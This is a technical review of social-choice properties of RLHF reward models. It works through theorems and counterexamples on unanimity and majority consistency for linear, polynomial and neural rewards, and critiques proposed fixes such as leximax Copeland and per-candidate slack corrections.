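In their conference slides, Ge and colleagues state that all reasonable loss-based methods fail both requirements. In voting theory, a method fails a requirement if it violates it in even one possible case, so this claim doesn't establish how often violations occur. In the paper, they stress that their results are theoretical and offer them as a way to examine and compare methods. As a later section discusses, Nasipuri and colleagues measured reversals in about 2 percent of unanimous pairs on one dataset.

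The example also depends on an unusual amount of conflict, since the two groups disagree about 14 of the 15 pairs. If most pairs of responses differ mainly in qualities that everyone values, such as correctness, many unanimous pairs will have large feature differences, and these pairs will largely determine the weights. Reversals seem more likely on contested topics, where the groups disagree about large differences and agree about small ones.

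Full agreement among many annotators is rare. If each annotator independently has a 95 percent chance of preferring one response, five annotators all agree 77 percent of the time, but a hundred do so only 0.6 percent of the time. The theorem's exact condition is therefore seldom met, but this hardly reduces the problem. If only 95 percent of the annotators preferred c′ to c, the pair would have less influence on the weights, and the fit would reverse the preference for a slightly wider range of ε. Halpern and colleagues accept that unanimity is rare, but defend studying it because every standard voting rule respects it in the classical setting, and a method that doesn't overrides the strongest consensus people can express.

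Unanimity is much more natural when the annotators are principles instead of people. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a written list of principles guides the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as an annotator that prefers whichever response satisfies it better. With principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response will often be better on all counts, and a developer would surely want it to score higher. The counterexample needs only two principles, one with twice the weight of the other, so a response could be both more helpful and less toxic than another and still get a lower reward.

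This reading assumes that each principle corresponds to a fixed direction in the embedding. Hollender and Kraiczy call this a simplification and motivate it with evidence that language models represent some high-level concepts this way. The reading also assumes that the developer collects a separate judgement for each principle. If a judge weighs all the principles at once and gives a single verdict, the developer cannot tell from the data which pairs were unanimous.

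Later training can amplify small errors in the reward. Two responses may start out equally likely, with rewards that differ by 0.01. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has a strength of 1, training makes the higher-reward response only 1 percent likelier than the other. If the strength is 0.01, training makes it 2.7 times as likely. Halpern and colleagues give this as a reason to take small aggregation errors seriously.

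In the example above, such magnification would do little harm, because c and c′ are at the bottom of the ranking and a weak penalty would shift nearly all the probability to a and its copy. But the argument also works if the copy of a gets the shift of (−ε, 1.5ε) and the copy of c gets the plain one. Everyone then prefers the copy of a to a itself, while for small ε the fit ranks a first. Best-of-N selection among the six responses would return a, and a policy trained with a weak penalty would strongly favour a over its copy.

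### Replies in defence of RLHF

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the way developers collect labels explains why RLHF works as well as it does even though reward models can violate such basic requirements. Usually at most one annotator labels each pair, so the recorded share for a response is either 0 or 1. If every pair has one label, a response's Borda score is the fraction of its comparisons that it won, and a response that beat all the others gets the highest score. If the labels also form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it, so the fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency.

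But the "majority" on each pair is then one person's choice. In the six-candidate example, if one annotator were chosen at random for each pair, their choices would match the true majority on all 14 disputed pairs only 0.3 percent of the time. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with the recorded labels, which may be far from what most people want. Nasipuri and colleagues add that Xiao and colleagues place no restriction on the reward class, and so Xiao and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover reversals that arise from shared weights.

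*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* instead evaluates RLHF by how useful the resulting model is to its users on average. If the training data come from the same distribution as the original model's outputs, RLHF can bring average usefulness close to the highest level any model could reach. If the two distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The paper concludes that RLHF does not usually fail just because users have different preferences.

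This is compatible with the theorem of Ge and colleagues. With the original weights, giving a person c instead of c′ reduces their benefit by at most ε, so a model can come close to the best average benefit while reversing a preference that everyone shares. Someone who cares about average benefit can reasonably regard such a reversal as harmless, but it is harder to excuse for someone who sees the reward as the result of a vote, since no annotator would object to correcting it. The condition about matching distributions also fits the geometry above, where the large reversals involved responses unlike those in the data.

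The penalty for drift could also reduce the damage, since users interact with the trained policy and not the reward. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that the Borda rule still violates key requirements when the penalty is included. These violations are separate from the reversals that shared weights cause, because the Borda rule itself respects unanimity. The penalty does improve the properties of the Nash policy described earlier, which the paper takes as an argument for preferring that approach to standard RLHF.

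## What does a more flexible reward function gain?

A linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference because all candidates share the same few weights. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that using a more flexible function, such as a polynomial or a neural network, does not by itself fix this. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for simple networks of any fixed width, some set of candidates makes the best fit rank a pair against every annotator's preference.

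### A quadratic counterexample

A quadratic reward in two features, x and y, has five weights:

r = θ₁x + θ₂y + θ₃x² + θ₄xy + θ₅y²

The counterexample has eight candidates. Two thirds of the annotators prefer whichever candidate has more of feature x, and the other third prefer whichever has more of feature y. In the table, δ is a small positive number.

| Candidate | Features (x, y) | Best score when δ = 0 |
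|---|---|---|
| c₀ | (δ, δ) | 0 |
| c₁ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| c₂ | (1.27, −1.54) | 0.27 |
| c₃ | (1.44, −1.89) | 0.44 |
| c₄ | (1.62, −2.24) | 0.62 |
| c₅ | (2.79, −3.58) | 0.79 |
| c₆ | (2.97, −3.94) | 0.97 |
| c₇ | (3.16, −4.31) | 1.16 |

The larger group ranks the candidates c₇, c₆, …, c₂, c₀, c₁, and the smaller group ranks them c₀, c₁, c₂, …, c₇. Everyone prefers c₀ to c₁, and the groups disagree about the other 27 pairs.

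Suppose first that δ is zero, so c₀ and c₁ have the same features. The last column gives the scores that a Bradley–Terry fit would give if every position had its own free score. Hollender and Kraiczy place the other six candidates so that the reward −x − y produces exactly these scores. No other reward can have a lower loss, so −x − y is a best quadratic fit, even though its quadratic coefficients are all zero.

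It is also the only best fit. Candidates c₂, c₃ and c₄ lie on the line 2x + y = 1, and c₅, c₆ and c₇ lie on the line 2x + y = 2. If another quadratic gave the same scores, its difference from −x − y would be a quadratic that is zero at all six points. A quadratic that is zero at three points of a line is zero along the whole line, so the difference would be a multiple of (2x + y − 1)(2x + y − 2). That product equals 2 at the origin, but the difference must be zero there too, so the difference is zero everywhere.

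When δ is positive, −x − y gives c₀ a reward of −2δ and c₁ a reward of 0. If δ is small, refitting changes the five weights only slightly, for the same reason as in the linear counterexample, so the best quadratic still ranks c₀ below c₁. Near the origin, the quadratic's reward falls as x grows, even though two thirds of the annotators want more x and none want less.

The quadratic terms help somewhat. If a developer fits a linear reward to these eight candidates, the reversal persists until δ reaches about 0.07, compared with about 0.006 for a quadratic reward.

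For polynomials of degree k, the same construction uses k lines with k + 1 candidates on each, plus c₀ and c₁. That makes 14 candidates for a cubic and 112 for degree 10. The proof requires a loss that is strictly convex, bounded below, and still decreasing when the winner's and loser's rewards are tied. The logistic and probit losses qualify. The hinge loss isn't strictly convex, so only the linear theorem of Ge and colleagues covers it. The quadratic fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the larger group's ranking matches every majority and the reward r = x would produce that ranking.

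### Which comes first, the formula or the candidates?

By the theorem, for any fixed degree there is a set of candidates on which the best polynomial fit can reverse a unanimous preference. If the candidates are fixed first, a polynomial of high enough degree avoids this. A cubic can give the eight candidates in the table any scores, so the best cubic is the same as a fit with free scores, which never reverses a unanimous preference. Making the cubic fail requires a new set of 14 candidates, and a polynomial of higher degree can give those any scores too.

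The theorem fixes the formula before choosing the responses, which is realistic because a developer also settles on the formula before seeing most of the responses it will score. However, real responses are not arranged on parallel lines to defeat a particular polynomial. The theorem shows that no fixed degree guarantees that a fitted polynomial will respect unanimous preferences, but it does not show how often one would reverse them in practice.

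### Networks with one hidden layer

Hollender and Kraiczy's second result is about networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. With two features and d hidden units, the reward is

r = β + Σ αᵢ·max(0, aᵢx + bᵢy + ηᵢ)

Each of the d units switches on or off when the input crosses a line in the plane. These lines divide the plane into at most 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 regions, and within each region the reward is a linear function plus a constant.

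To prove this, Hollender and Kraiczy construct a network whose reward has a different slope in each of d parallel strips. In each strip they place three times as many candidates as a network with d units can have linear regions, so in any such network at least three candidates from the same strip share a region. Those three don't lie on a line, so their scores determine the network's slope in that region. Hollender and Kraiczy choose the slopes so that producing them takes all d units, which leaves none to change the slope near a chosen candidate. Everyone prefers a near-copy of that candidate to the original, but every best-fitting network gives the near-copy a lower reward.

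This construction needs 27 candidates for 2 hidden units, 1,683 for 10 and about 1.5 billion for 1,000. Smaller counterexamples may exist, but these numbers are not evidence that one would arise when a wide network is fitted to an ordinary dataset.

The theorem also limits each parameter to a range from −W to W, and it shows only that for each width, unanimity fails for some finite W. It describes the best-fitting network, which training may not find. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that similar failures occur in deeper networks on frozen embeddings and in transformers of a fixed architecture, again with bounded parameters.

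### Fitting every candidate freely

Neither theorem rules out a network large enough to give every compared candidate its own score. With unlimited weights, 26 hidden units are enough for the 27 candidates on which a network with two hidden units fails. The larger network can project the candidates onto a line where each has a different position, then join their scores with straight segments. Its best fit is then the same as if each candidate's score were chosen freely, so it respects every unanimous preference among those candidates.

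Large reward models may often be in this position, since they have billions of parameters and typically learn from perhaps a hundred thousand pairs. But their datasets usually have only one label per pair, so fitting every label wouldn't show that the model matches a preference shared by a whole population.

A reward function that can score the compared candidates freely can be erratic on other responses. In the eight-candidate example, free scores put c₀ about 0.56 above c₁, however small δ is. If δ is 0.006, a function that matches these scores must have a slope of at least 66 somewhere between the two, although the scores of all eight candidates span only about 1.5. The comparisons don't determine whether the reward levels off, keeps climbing or drops again for a new response just past c₀ in the same direction.

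Nasipuri and colleagues run into an extreme form of this problem. They add corrections to the linear rewards of the compared candidates, and these are enough to satisfy unanimity on the data. But a new response has no correction, so only the linear part scores it, and that part may still reverse unanimous preferences.

A larger reward class also weakens the error guarantee for a given number of comparisons. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a bound for Bradley–Terry rewards between 0 and 1, assuming that the true reward is in the class. With high probability, the sum of squared errors in the fitted reward gaps over the compared pairs is at most a constant plus 2e·ln N, where N is the number of functions in the class. If each weight is stored with the same number of bits, ln N is proportional to the number of weights. A model with a million weights therefore needs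 nearly 500 times as many comparisons as a linear layer with 2,048 for the same guaranteed average error. Like the earlier bound for linear rewards, this one covers only the compared pairs.

Such bounds are far too pessimistic about real networks, since, given tens of thousands of comparisons, trained encoders predicted choices on new pairs better than frozen ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that a new output layer on a frozen 27-billion-parameter model did worse on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 than an eight-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on preferences. These gains are in predicting choices, and neither comparison measured whether the trained models reverse fewer unanimous preferences.

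### Information lost and inconsistency that remains

The embedding also limits a reward model, because candidates with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this limit from the limit of having a single score. For each pair, let p be the pooled preference probability and q the model's prediction. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the embedding can't tell apart from this one. The excess loss is the amount by which the logistic loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every p. It splits exactly into two parts:

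excess loss = average of KL(p‖p̃) + average of KL(p̃‖q)

The first part, the *embedding loss*, measures the information that the embedding discards by treating different responses as the same. The second, the *agreement cost*, measures how far the model's predictions are from the averaged preferences. The split is exact because q depends only on the embedding. Within a group of pairs that the embedding can't distinguish, q is constant, so only the average of p affects how well q fits.

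Their example has three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and two-thirds majorities whose preferences form a cycle. An embedding that keeps only the first feature merges the first and third responses. Keeping both features separates all three, but the preferences then violate the loop-sum condition, so no score can fit them.

The table gives the lowest attainable loss for each embedding when both responses in a pair are drawn independently at random.

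| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| First feature only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The best reward gives all three responses the same score in every row. Adding the second feature moves the loss from one column to the other and leaves the total unchanged. A large embedding loss therefore doesn't mean that better features would improve the fit.

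The agreement cost is also ambiguous when the output layer is restricted. In practice, an embedding with thousands of entries rarely gives two different responses the same vector, so its embedding loss is close to zero and nearly all of the excess loss counts as agreement cost. If the output layer is linear, this cost includes loss from preferences that a different function of the same embedding could have fitted.

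### Is an intermediate embedding size best?

Dong and colleagues argue that both very small and very large embeddings can be suboptimal, because a richer embedding lowers the embedding loss but exposes more cycles. They assume that each larger embedding distinguishes everything the smaller one did, so any reward computed from the smaller embedding can also be computed from the larger one. If the output function is unrestricted, the lowest attainable loss on the full population therefore can't rise as the embedding grows. At the optimum, the embedding loss must fall by at least as much as the agreement cost rises.

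Their theorem doesn't contradict this, because it gives a lower bound on the loss and not the loss itself. Let e be the average squared difference between p and p̃, which shrinks as the embedding gets finer. Once they bound the number of visible cycles in terms of e, the lower bound becomes

(2 − b)·e + constant

Here b = 3ℓ²/(2m²), where m is the strength of the cycles being counted and ℓ = ln((1 + 2m)/(1 − 2m)). Since ℓ is at least 4m, b is at least 24. The bound therefore rises steadily as the embedding gets finer, with no minimum at an intermediate size. The lowest attainable loss can still fall towards the bound as the bound rises.

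The theorem also considers only rewards whose predicted probability for every pair is no further from ½ than p̃ is. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit can break this condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild. In the earlier example, 60 percent of annotators prefer A to C, but the fit predicts 78 percent. The allowed range also changes with the embedding, so a reward allowed under a coarse embedding may be forbidden under a finer one.

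This restriction alone can make an intermediate size best. Suppose 90 percent of annotators prefer A to B, but they split evenly between A and C and between B and C. If the embedding separates all three responses, the two even splits force them to have equal scores. If a coarser embedding merges B and C, an average of 70 percent of annotators prefer A to the merged pair, so A can score higher.

| Embedding and allowed rewards | Lowest excess loss, summed over the three pairs |
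|---|---|
| B and C merged, restricted | 0.20 |
| All separate, restricted | 0.37 |
| All separate, unrestricted | 0.15 |

The finer embedding is worse only because the restriction forbids the rewards that would make it better.

Dong and colleagues also tested their claim on simulated preferences and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (their rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). They embedded the items with pretrained sentence encoders, grouped items that had the same reduced embedding, and fitted one Bradley–Terry score per group. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, though the researchers say only that this may be true for MT-Bench.

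The two opposite trends are expected from the definitions. When all items are in one group, the loss is entirely embedding loss, and when each item is in its own group, it is entirely agreement cost. Only the rise in the total would support the claim, and that rise has several possible explanations.

Overfitting is unlikely to be the cause on the real datasets, because the researchers computed the losses on the full data and describe no separate test set. Adding free scores cannot raise the lowest attainable loss on the data used for fitting. The fitting procedure also does not impose the theorem's restriction on predicted probabilities. If the groups are nested, as they are by construction in the simulations, the most likely explanation is incomplete optimisation. The researchers used gradient descent with a shrinking step size, which can stop before a larger set of scores has converged.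 Because the loss is convex in these scores, running a standard solver to convergence would show whether this is the cause. Sampling error in the estimated losses could also contribute in the simulations.

The researchers repeated the analysis for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in a response's log-probability from the original model as the reward. Here, they kept the language model fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group. They didn't refit anything for each embedding size, so the total can rise just because nobody minimised it.

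An embedding of intermediate size may still predict new comparisons best. A finer embedding requires the developer to estimate more from the same data, and the extra estimation error can outweigh the gain in information. This can happen even when all annotators agree and their comparisons contain no cycles. Testing for it would require fitting each reward function to convergence and evaluating it on held-out comparisons.

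### Training the embedding and the reward together

Dong and colleagues prove two results against the expectation that training the encoder together with the output layer will automatically find the best embedding, but their model of joint training differs from ordinary training on a fixed dataset. In each round, the developer fits the embedding and reward to comparisons of the current responses. The developer then multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is its fitted reward and β is a positive constant, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The next round uses this new distribution.

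Their first result is that, with the embedding held fixed, the average squared error e grows from one round to the next if the reweighting favours pairs that the embedding represents badly, and shrinks if it favours pairs it represents well. The share of triples that form a cycle changes in a similar way. Fitting the reward doesn't control either effect, so neither quantity is sure to fall.

The second result is that the process can settle only when every response that still has positive probability has the same reward. Otherwise, multiplying by e^(βr) would change the distribution again. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and the fitted reward gap between them is always 1. With β = 1, the higher-reward response is 2.7 times as likely as the other after one round and 20 times as likely after three, and the ratio keeps growing.

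This depends on starting each round from the previous distribution. Standard RLHF instead penalises drift from a fixed original model, so with a penalty of strength 1 the ratio would stay at 2.7. The process can therefore converge while the reward still distinguishes between responses, and the second result doesn't apply.

In a ten-round simulation that started from a constant embedding, the total excess loss and the embedding loss both rose, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the number of dimensions. The distribution of responses changed each round, so the losses were measured on different mixes of pairs. A higher loss in a later round could mean that the remaining comparisons were harder to predict, even if the reward had not become worse on the original ones.

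If the comparisons stay fixed, joint training can't raise the lowest attainable training loss, because the encoder can always be left unchanged. Neither of these results shows whether the jointly trained reward does better on new responses or reverses fewer unanimous preferences among them.

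## Can other fitting rules or other data restore unanimity?

A developer can keep the linear reward and change either the rule for choosing its weights or the comparison data. The simplest change is to replace the individual judgements on each pair with the majority verdict and fit the usual loss to those verdicts. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments already do this, treating minority votes as noise.

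### Fitting to majority verdicts

Ge and colleagues prove that this change guarantees pairwise majority consistency for any loss that never decreases as the reward gap gets worse and is somewhere lower than at a tie. If some weights reproduce the majority ranking, scaling them up brings the loss on every pair arbitrarily close to its minimum. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, and the loss on that pair is at least its value at a tie.

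In the six-candidate counterexample, the majority verdicts match the larger group's ranking. The weights (1, 1) produce that ranking, so the new fit puts c′ above c, as everyone prefers. More generally, a unanimous preference is also a majority preference, so unanimity holds whenever the majority ranking is realizable.

With only two features and an odd number of annotators who all have linear rewards, this covers every case where unanimity applies, meaning that the annotators all agree on at least one pair. In these cases, their weight vectors all lie on one side of a line through the origin and can be sorted by angle. For any other pair, the annotators who prefer the first candidate are all at one end of this order. So the majority agrees with the middle annotator on every pair, and that annotator's ranking is realizable.

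The drawback is that a 51–49 split counts as much as a unanimous preference, and the sizes of the reward gaps lose their meaning. If the majority ranking is realizable, the verdicts are separable, so the developer has to limit the size of the weights. That limit can reverse the ranking of a pair with similar features, as in the earlier example with one consistent annotator.

Xiao and colleagues study fitting a reward to the majority verdict on each pair, when the reward can score each candidate freely. The fitted reward then ranks candidates by the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many others each candidate beats by majority. This follows from the Borda result, since each pair now has a single verdict. In the earlier example, 60 percent of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A, so the Copeland scores are 2, 1 and 0. A comes first, whereas the ordinary fit put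 B first.

Xiao and colleagues prove that this fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency, *majority consistency* (a candidate that most annotators rank first comes first) and *Condorcet consistency* (a candidate that beats every other by majority comes first). The Copeland rule also respects unanimity, because if everyone prefers a to b and each annotator has a consistent ranking, then a beats b and everything that b beats.

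### Why a linear reward needs more than majorities

The Copeland rule relies on being free to output any ranking. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule can secure unanimity if it sees only the majority verdicts and must output a linear reward. Their proof uses nine candidates with four features:

- P₁ to P₄ each have a 1 in the feature with their number and 0 elsewhere.
- N₁ to N₄ have −1 in place of the 1.
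- S has 0.2 in every feature.

No linear reward can rank S first. If the largest absolute weight is 1, S scores at most 0.8, but one of the P or N candidates scores 1.

The original proof uses five annotators whose majority preferences contain a cycle, but the proof also works with three annotators and no cycle. Suppose one annotator ranks P₂ first, another P₃ and the third P₄. Each ranks S second, then the remaining P candidates in numerical order, then the N candidates in the reverse of that annotator's order for the P candidates. These rankings are realizable. For example, weights of 0.03, 1, 0.02 and 0.01 give a reward of 1 to P₂, 0.212 to S and at most 0.03 to the other P candidates.

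The majorities in this group produce the ranking S, P₁, P₂, P₃, P₄, N₄, N₃, N₂, N₁. All three annotators put S above P₁.

Now suppose the three first choices are P₁, P₃ and P₄ instead, with the rest of each ranking built the same way. The majority verdicts don't change, but this time everyone puts S above P₂. Similar groups unanimously put S above P₃ or above P₄. A rule that sees only majorities can't tell the four groups apart, so it must give them all the same reward. That reward places some candidate above S, and in at least one of the groups everyone prefers S to that candidate. (All four groups put S above every N candidate.)

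The failure arises because the majority ranking, though perfectly consistent, isn't realizable. Pairwise majority consistency imposes no requirement in this case, so fitting to the verdicts can satisfy it and still violate unanimity.

### Leximax Copeland subject to unanimity

Ge and colleagues' remedy is to record which preferences are unanimous and treat them as constraints. Their rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, builds a realizable ranking from the top down:

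1. For each pair, record which candidate the majority prefers and whether the preference is unanimous.
2. Give each candidate its Copeland score, the number of others it beats.
3. For first place, try the candidates from the highest score down. For each one, run a linear program that looks for weights that put it above all the others and respect every unanimous preference. The first candidate to pass takes the place.
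4. Keep the places filled so far as constraints, and fill the next place in the same way.

Suppose four candidates have features F = (3, 0), G = (0, 3), H = (0, 0) and M = (1, 1). Three annotators rank them F, M, G, H; G, M, F, H; and H, M, G, F. Weights of (1, 0.1), (0.1, 1) and (−1, −0.8) produce these rankings. The Copeland scores are 3 for M, 2 for G, 1 for F and 0 for H.

| Place | Candidate tried | Result |
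|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | Fails: its features are the average of the other three |
| 1 | G | Passes |
| 2 | M | Passes |
| 3 | F | Passes |
| 4 | H | Takes the last place |

The output ranking is G, M, F, H. Weights of (1, 3) produce it, with rewards of 9, 4, 3 and 0 respectively. M beats every other candidate by majority but comes second because no linear reward can put it first.

The annotators in this example do not all agree on any pair, so the unanimity constraints have no effect. The constraints do change the ranking in the nine-candidate example. In the group that unanimously prefers S to P₁, S fails the test for first place, and P₁ has the next highest Copeland score. P₁ would come first without the constraints, but they make it fail too, so P₂ comes first and S comes second.

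The rule satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency, majority consistency and *winner monotonicity*, which means that the winning candidate still wins if an annotator moves it up in their ranking. But the rule lacks *separability*, so it can produce the same ranking for two separate groups of annotators and a different one when the developer pools their votes.

Ge and colleagues also consider a linear version of the Kemeny rule, which outputs the realizable ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual judgements. It satisfies separability and pairwise majority consistency but violates unanimity. Minimising the number of disagreements directly, which convex losses only approximate, would therefore not restore unanimity either.

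### The assumption about annotators

Ge and colleagues assume that every annotator's ranking is realizable. This ensures that the unanimity constraints are compatible, because any annotator's own weights satisfy all of them. One annotator with a realizable ranking is enough for the rule to run.

Nasipuri and colleagues point out that if no weights satisfy the constraints, the rule can't fill even the first place and returns nothing. This would happen if the reader who wants an email's greeting and sign-off to match were the only annotator, or if all the other annotators agreed with that reader.

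The rule needs only the majority verdict on each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from a sample of annotators, or fitting weights to each person's comparisons and inferring the person's full ranking from those weights. A small sample creates false constraints. With five annotators per pair, a pair on which the population is evenly split looks unanimous one time in 16. With one label per pair, as in most preference datasets, every recorded preference counts as unanimous, so the rule works only if the data are separable.

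The rule can also require a lot of computation. It may have to solve a linear program for every remaining candidate at every place in the ranking, which could mean about two million programs for 2,000 candidates.

The guarantee is also limited to the candidates in the data. In the six-candidate counterexample, the rule returns the larger group's ranking, which weights of (1, 0.7) can produce. If two new responses have features that differ by (−1, 1.1), both groups prefer the first, but these weights give it a reward 0.23 lower than the second. Weights of (1, 1) produce the same ranking of the six candidates and also rank the new pair correctly, but the rule allows either set of weights.

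Ge and colleagues describe "subject to Pareto optimality" as a tool that can be combined with other rules. A developer could minimise the ordinary logistic loss over only the weights that respect every unanimous pair. The constraints are linear, so the problem stays convex and needs only one optimisation. In the six-candidate example with very small ε, this changes the weights from (0.47, 0) to about (0.34, 0.23). At the new weights c′ and c tie, so the developer would also have to require a small positive gap. This approach still uses the size of each majority, but it doesn't guarantee pairwise majority consistency.

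### A correction for each candidate

Nasipuri and colleagues need no assumption about the annotators. In October 2026, they proposed adding a separate correction, or *slack*, to each candidate's reward:

r(c) = θ·x(c) + ε_c

Large enough corrections can produce any ranking, so the method minimises their total size, Σ|ε_c|. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, and the reward gap must be at least η for every preference on a list. In the main experiments, η is 0.00001. A single linear program finds the solution.

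The list contains the majority preferences, except for some that the method drops to break cycles. The method sorts the candidates by how many others beat them, fewest first, and drops any majority preference for a later candidate over an earlier one. It never drops a unanimous preference, because when everyone prefers one candidate to another, the preferred candidate always has fewer defeats. The corrected rewards satisfy unanimity, pairwise majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency.

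In the earlier example, the short, medium and long answers have features 0, 1 and 2. If the annotators rank them medium, long, short, and η is 0.001, the best solution has a weight of 0.0005 and a correction of 0.0015 for the medium answer. The rewards are then 0.002 for medium, 0.001 for long and 0 for short. The linear part alone still ranks long above medium.

Only the weights can score a new response, and the weights that need the smallest corrections may rank badly by themselves. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one annotator and four candidates at −3, −2, −1 and 60 on a line. The annotator ranks them, from best to worst, −1, −2, 60, −3. The total correction is smallest with a negative weight, which reverses four of the six pairs, although a positive weight would reverse only two.

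A second program therefore adds a penalty for the linear part's own errors:

λ · Σ max(0, η − θ·(x(a) − x(b)))

The sum runs over the listed preferences for a over b, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, λ = 30 gives a positive weight and only two reversals, but the total correction rises from 3.03 to 4.95.

This penalty is a hinge loss fitted to majority verdicts. The list also depends only on majorities, since it treats unanimous preferences like any other majority preference. So if the programs break ties consistently, Ge and colleagues' impossibility result applies to the deployed weights. The linear part that the developer uses cannot be guaranteed to respect unanimity, although the corrected reward always does.

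### The Habermas Machine test

Nasipuri and colleagues tested their method on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project that used a language model to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements that the model had written on a topic. The researchers sampled 500 elections at a time, which gave 2,000 candidates, and described each candidate by a frozen embedding with 768 entries.

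The deployed weights from the second program reversed 1.39 percent of the listed preferences and 0.44 percent of the unanimous ones. A linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed 17.51 and 2.24 percent. Without the penalty, the slack method reversed 1.59 and 0.65 percent.

The percentages imply that about a quarter of the preferences were unanimous. Since 500 elections have at most 3,000 pairs, the difference on unanimous pairs is roughly 3 reversals versus 17.

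The researchers counted reversals on the same preferences they used for fitting and report no results on held-out ones. The slack method was therefore scored on almost exactly what it minimises, whereas Bradley–Terry minimises a different loss. A small error on the fitted data also isn't surprising with this many features. Cover's count, extended to 500 separate sets of four candidates, implies that about 960 features in general position would be enough to reproduce half of all possible combinations of rankings perfectly. With 768 features, a method that tries to minimise reversals could probably fit even arbitrary rankings fairly well.

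The Bradley–Terry baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. The researchers stopped its optimiser after at most 100 iterations and kept each weight between −1 and 1. The weight limit restricts a logistic loss much more than the slack method, because the logistic loss for a 4–1 split is lowest at a gap of 1.39, while the slack method needs gaps of only 0.00001.

Further tests used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the embeddings to fewer features. The table gives the percentage of preferences reversed in samples of 500 elections.

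| Features | All, slack method | All, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous, slack method | Unanimous, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48 | 25.71 | 9.26 | 8.34 |
| 250 | 20.60 | 23.91 | 8.04 | 6.29 |
| 500 | 13.31 | 20.50 | 5.07 | 3.34 |
| 768 | 1.39 | 17.51 | 0.44 | 2.24 |

With 500 features or fewer, Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the slack method, even with the handicapped optimiser. A likely reason is that the ordinary loss uses all five votes, so a 5–0 pair influences the weights more than a 3–2 pair. The slack method treats the two alike, so it uses some of its limited flexibility to fit narrow majorities. In samples of 100 elections, the slack method did slightly better on unanimous pairs with 25, 50 or 75 features and slightly worse with 100.

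These results support using the slack method to measure how far a set of preferences is from what the features can express. They are much weaker evidence that its weights would respect unanimous preferences on new questions. Fitting both methods on some elections and counting reversals on others would test this directly.

### Comparisons in every direction

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data. They consider an ideal dataset in which the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. If the annotators have linear rewards and at least two of them have weights in different directions, the fitted linear reward respects unanimity on every possible pair of responses, including pairs that nobody has compared. This holds for the logistic, probit and hinge losses, among others.

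The proof relies on symmetry. When all directions are equally common, the loss from one annotator's choices depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to that annotator's weights, and a smaller angle gives a lower loss. Suppose the fit ranks some pair against everyone's preference. Then turning the fitted vector towards that pair's feature difference, without changing its length, can reduce its angle to every annotator's weights. This would lower the total loss, so the original vector can't have been the best fit.

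For the logistic loss, symmetry also gives the direction of the fit exactly. It is the average of the annotators' weight vectors after scaling each to length 1. In the six-candidate example, two thirds of the annotators have weights (1, 1) and one third have (−1, 0), so the fit points along

⅔·(0.71, 0.71) + ⅓·(−1, 0) = (0.14, 0.47)

A response that every annotator scores higher must also score higher under this average. With the original six candidates, the fit was (0.47, 0), so the second feature had zero weight.

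The averaging also explains why majorities can still lose. If 51 percent of annotators care only about the first feature and 49 percent only about the second, the fit gives the two features almost equal weight. Pairwise majority consistency would require the fit to follow the 51 percent on every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt this is desirable, because a tiny change in the groups' sizes would switch the reward from one group's weights to the other's.

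The logistic fit can reverse a unanimous preference even when the directions of the feature differences are uniform. Hollender and Kraiczy construct such a case, in which the differences are slightly longer along one axis than along the other. Lengths can vary safely only if they are unrelated to direction. A developer can make all lengths equal by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss, which doesn't change any linear annotator's preferences.

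In the six-candidate example, this rescaling alone restores unanimity, even though the directions are far from uniform. For very small ε, the fitted weights become about (0.34, 1.15), which put c′ clearly above c because the tiny difference between them now counts as much as any other.

Rescaling has a drawback for the same reason. Two paraphrases of one answer may differ only in ways nobody cares about, so the choice between them is nearly random, but after rescaling it influences the weights as much as a choice between a good answer and a bad one. If annotators are more consistent when responses differ more, rescaling also discards that information.

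### How far real data are from uniform

Halpern and colleagues note that the model-written responses in preference datasets tend to cluster around a few kinds of answer, with many near-duplicates. Comparisons between the same two clusters therefore all point in nearly the same direction. Reweighting comparisons can correct an imbalance among the directions present, but adding a missing direction requires new data, and there may be no sensible pair of responses that differ in that direction alone.

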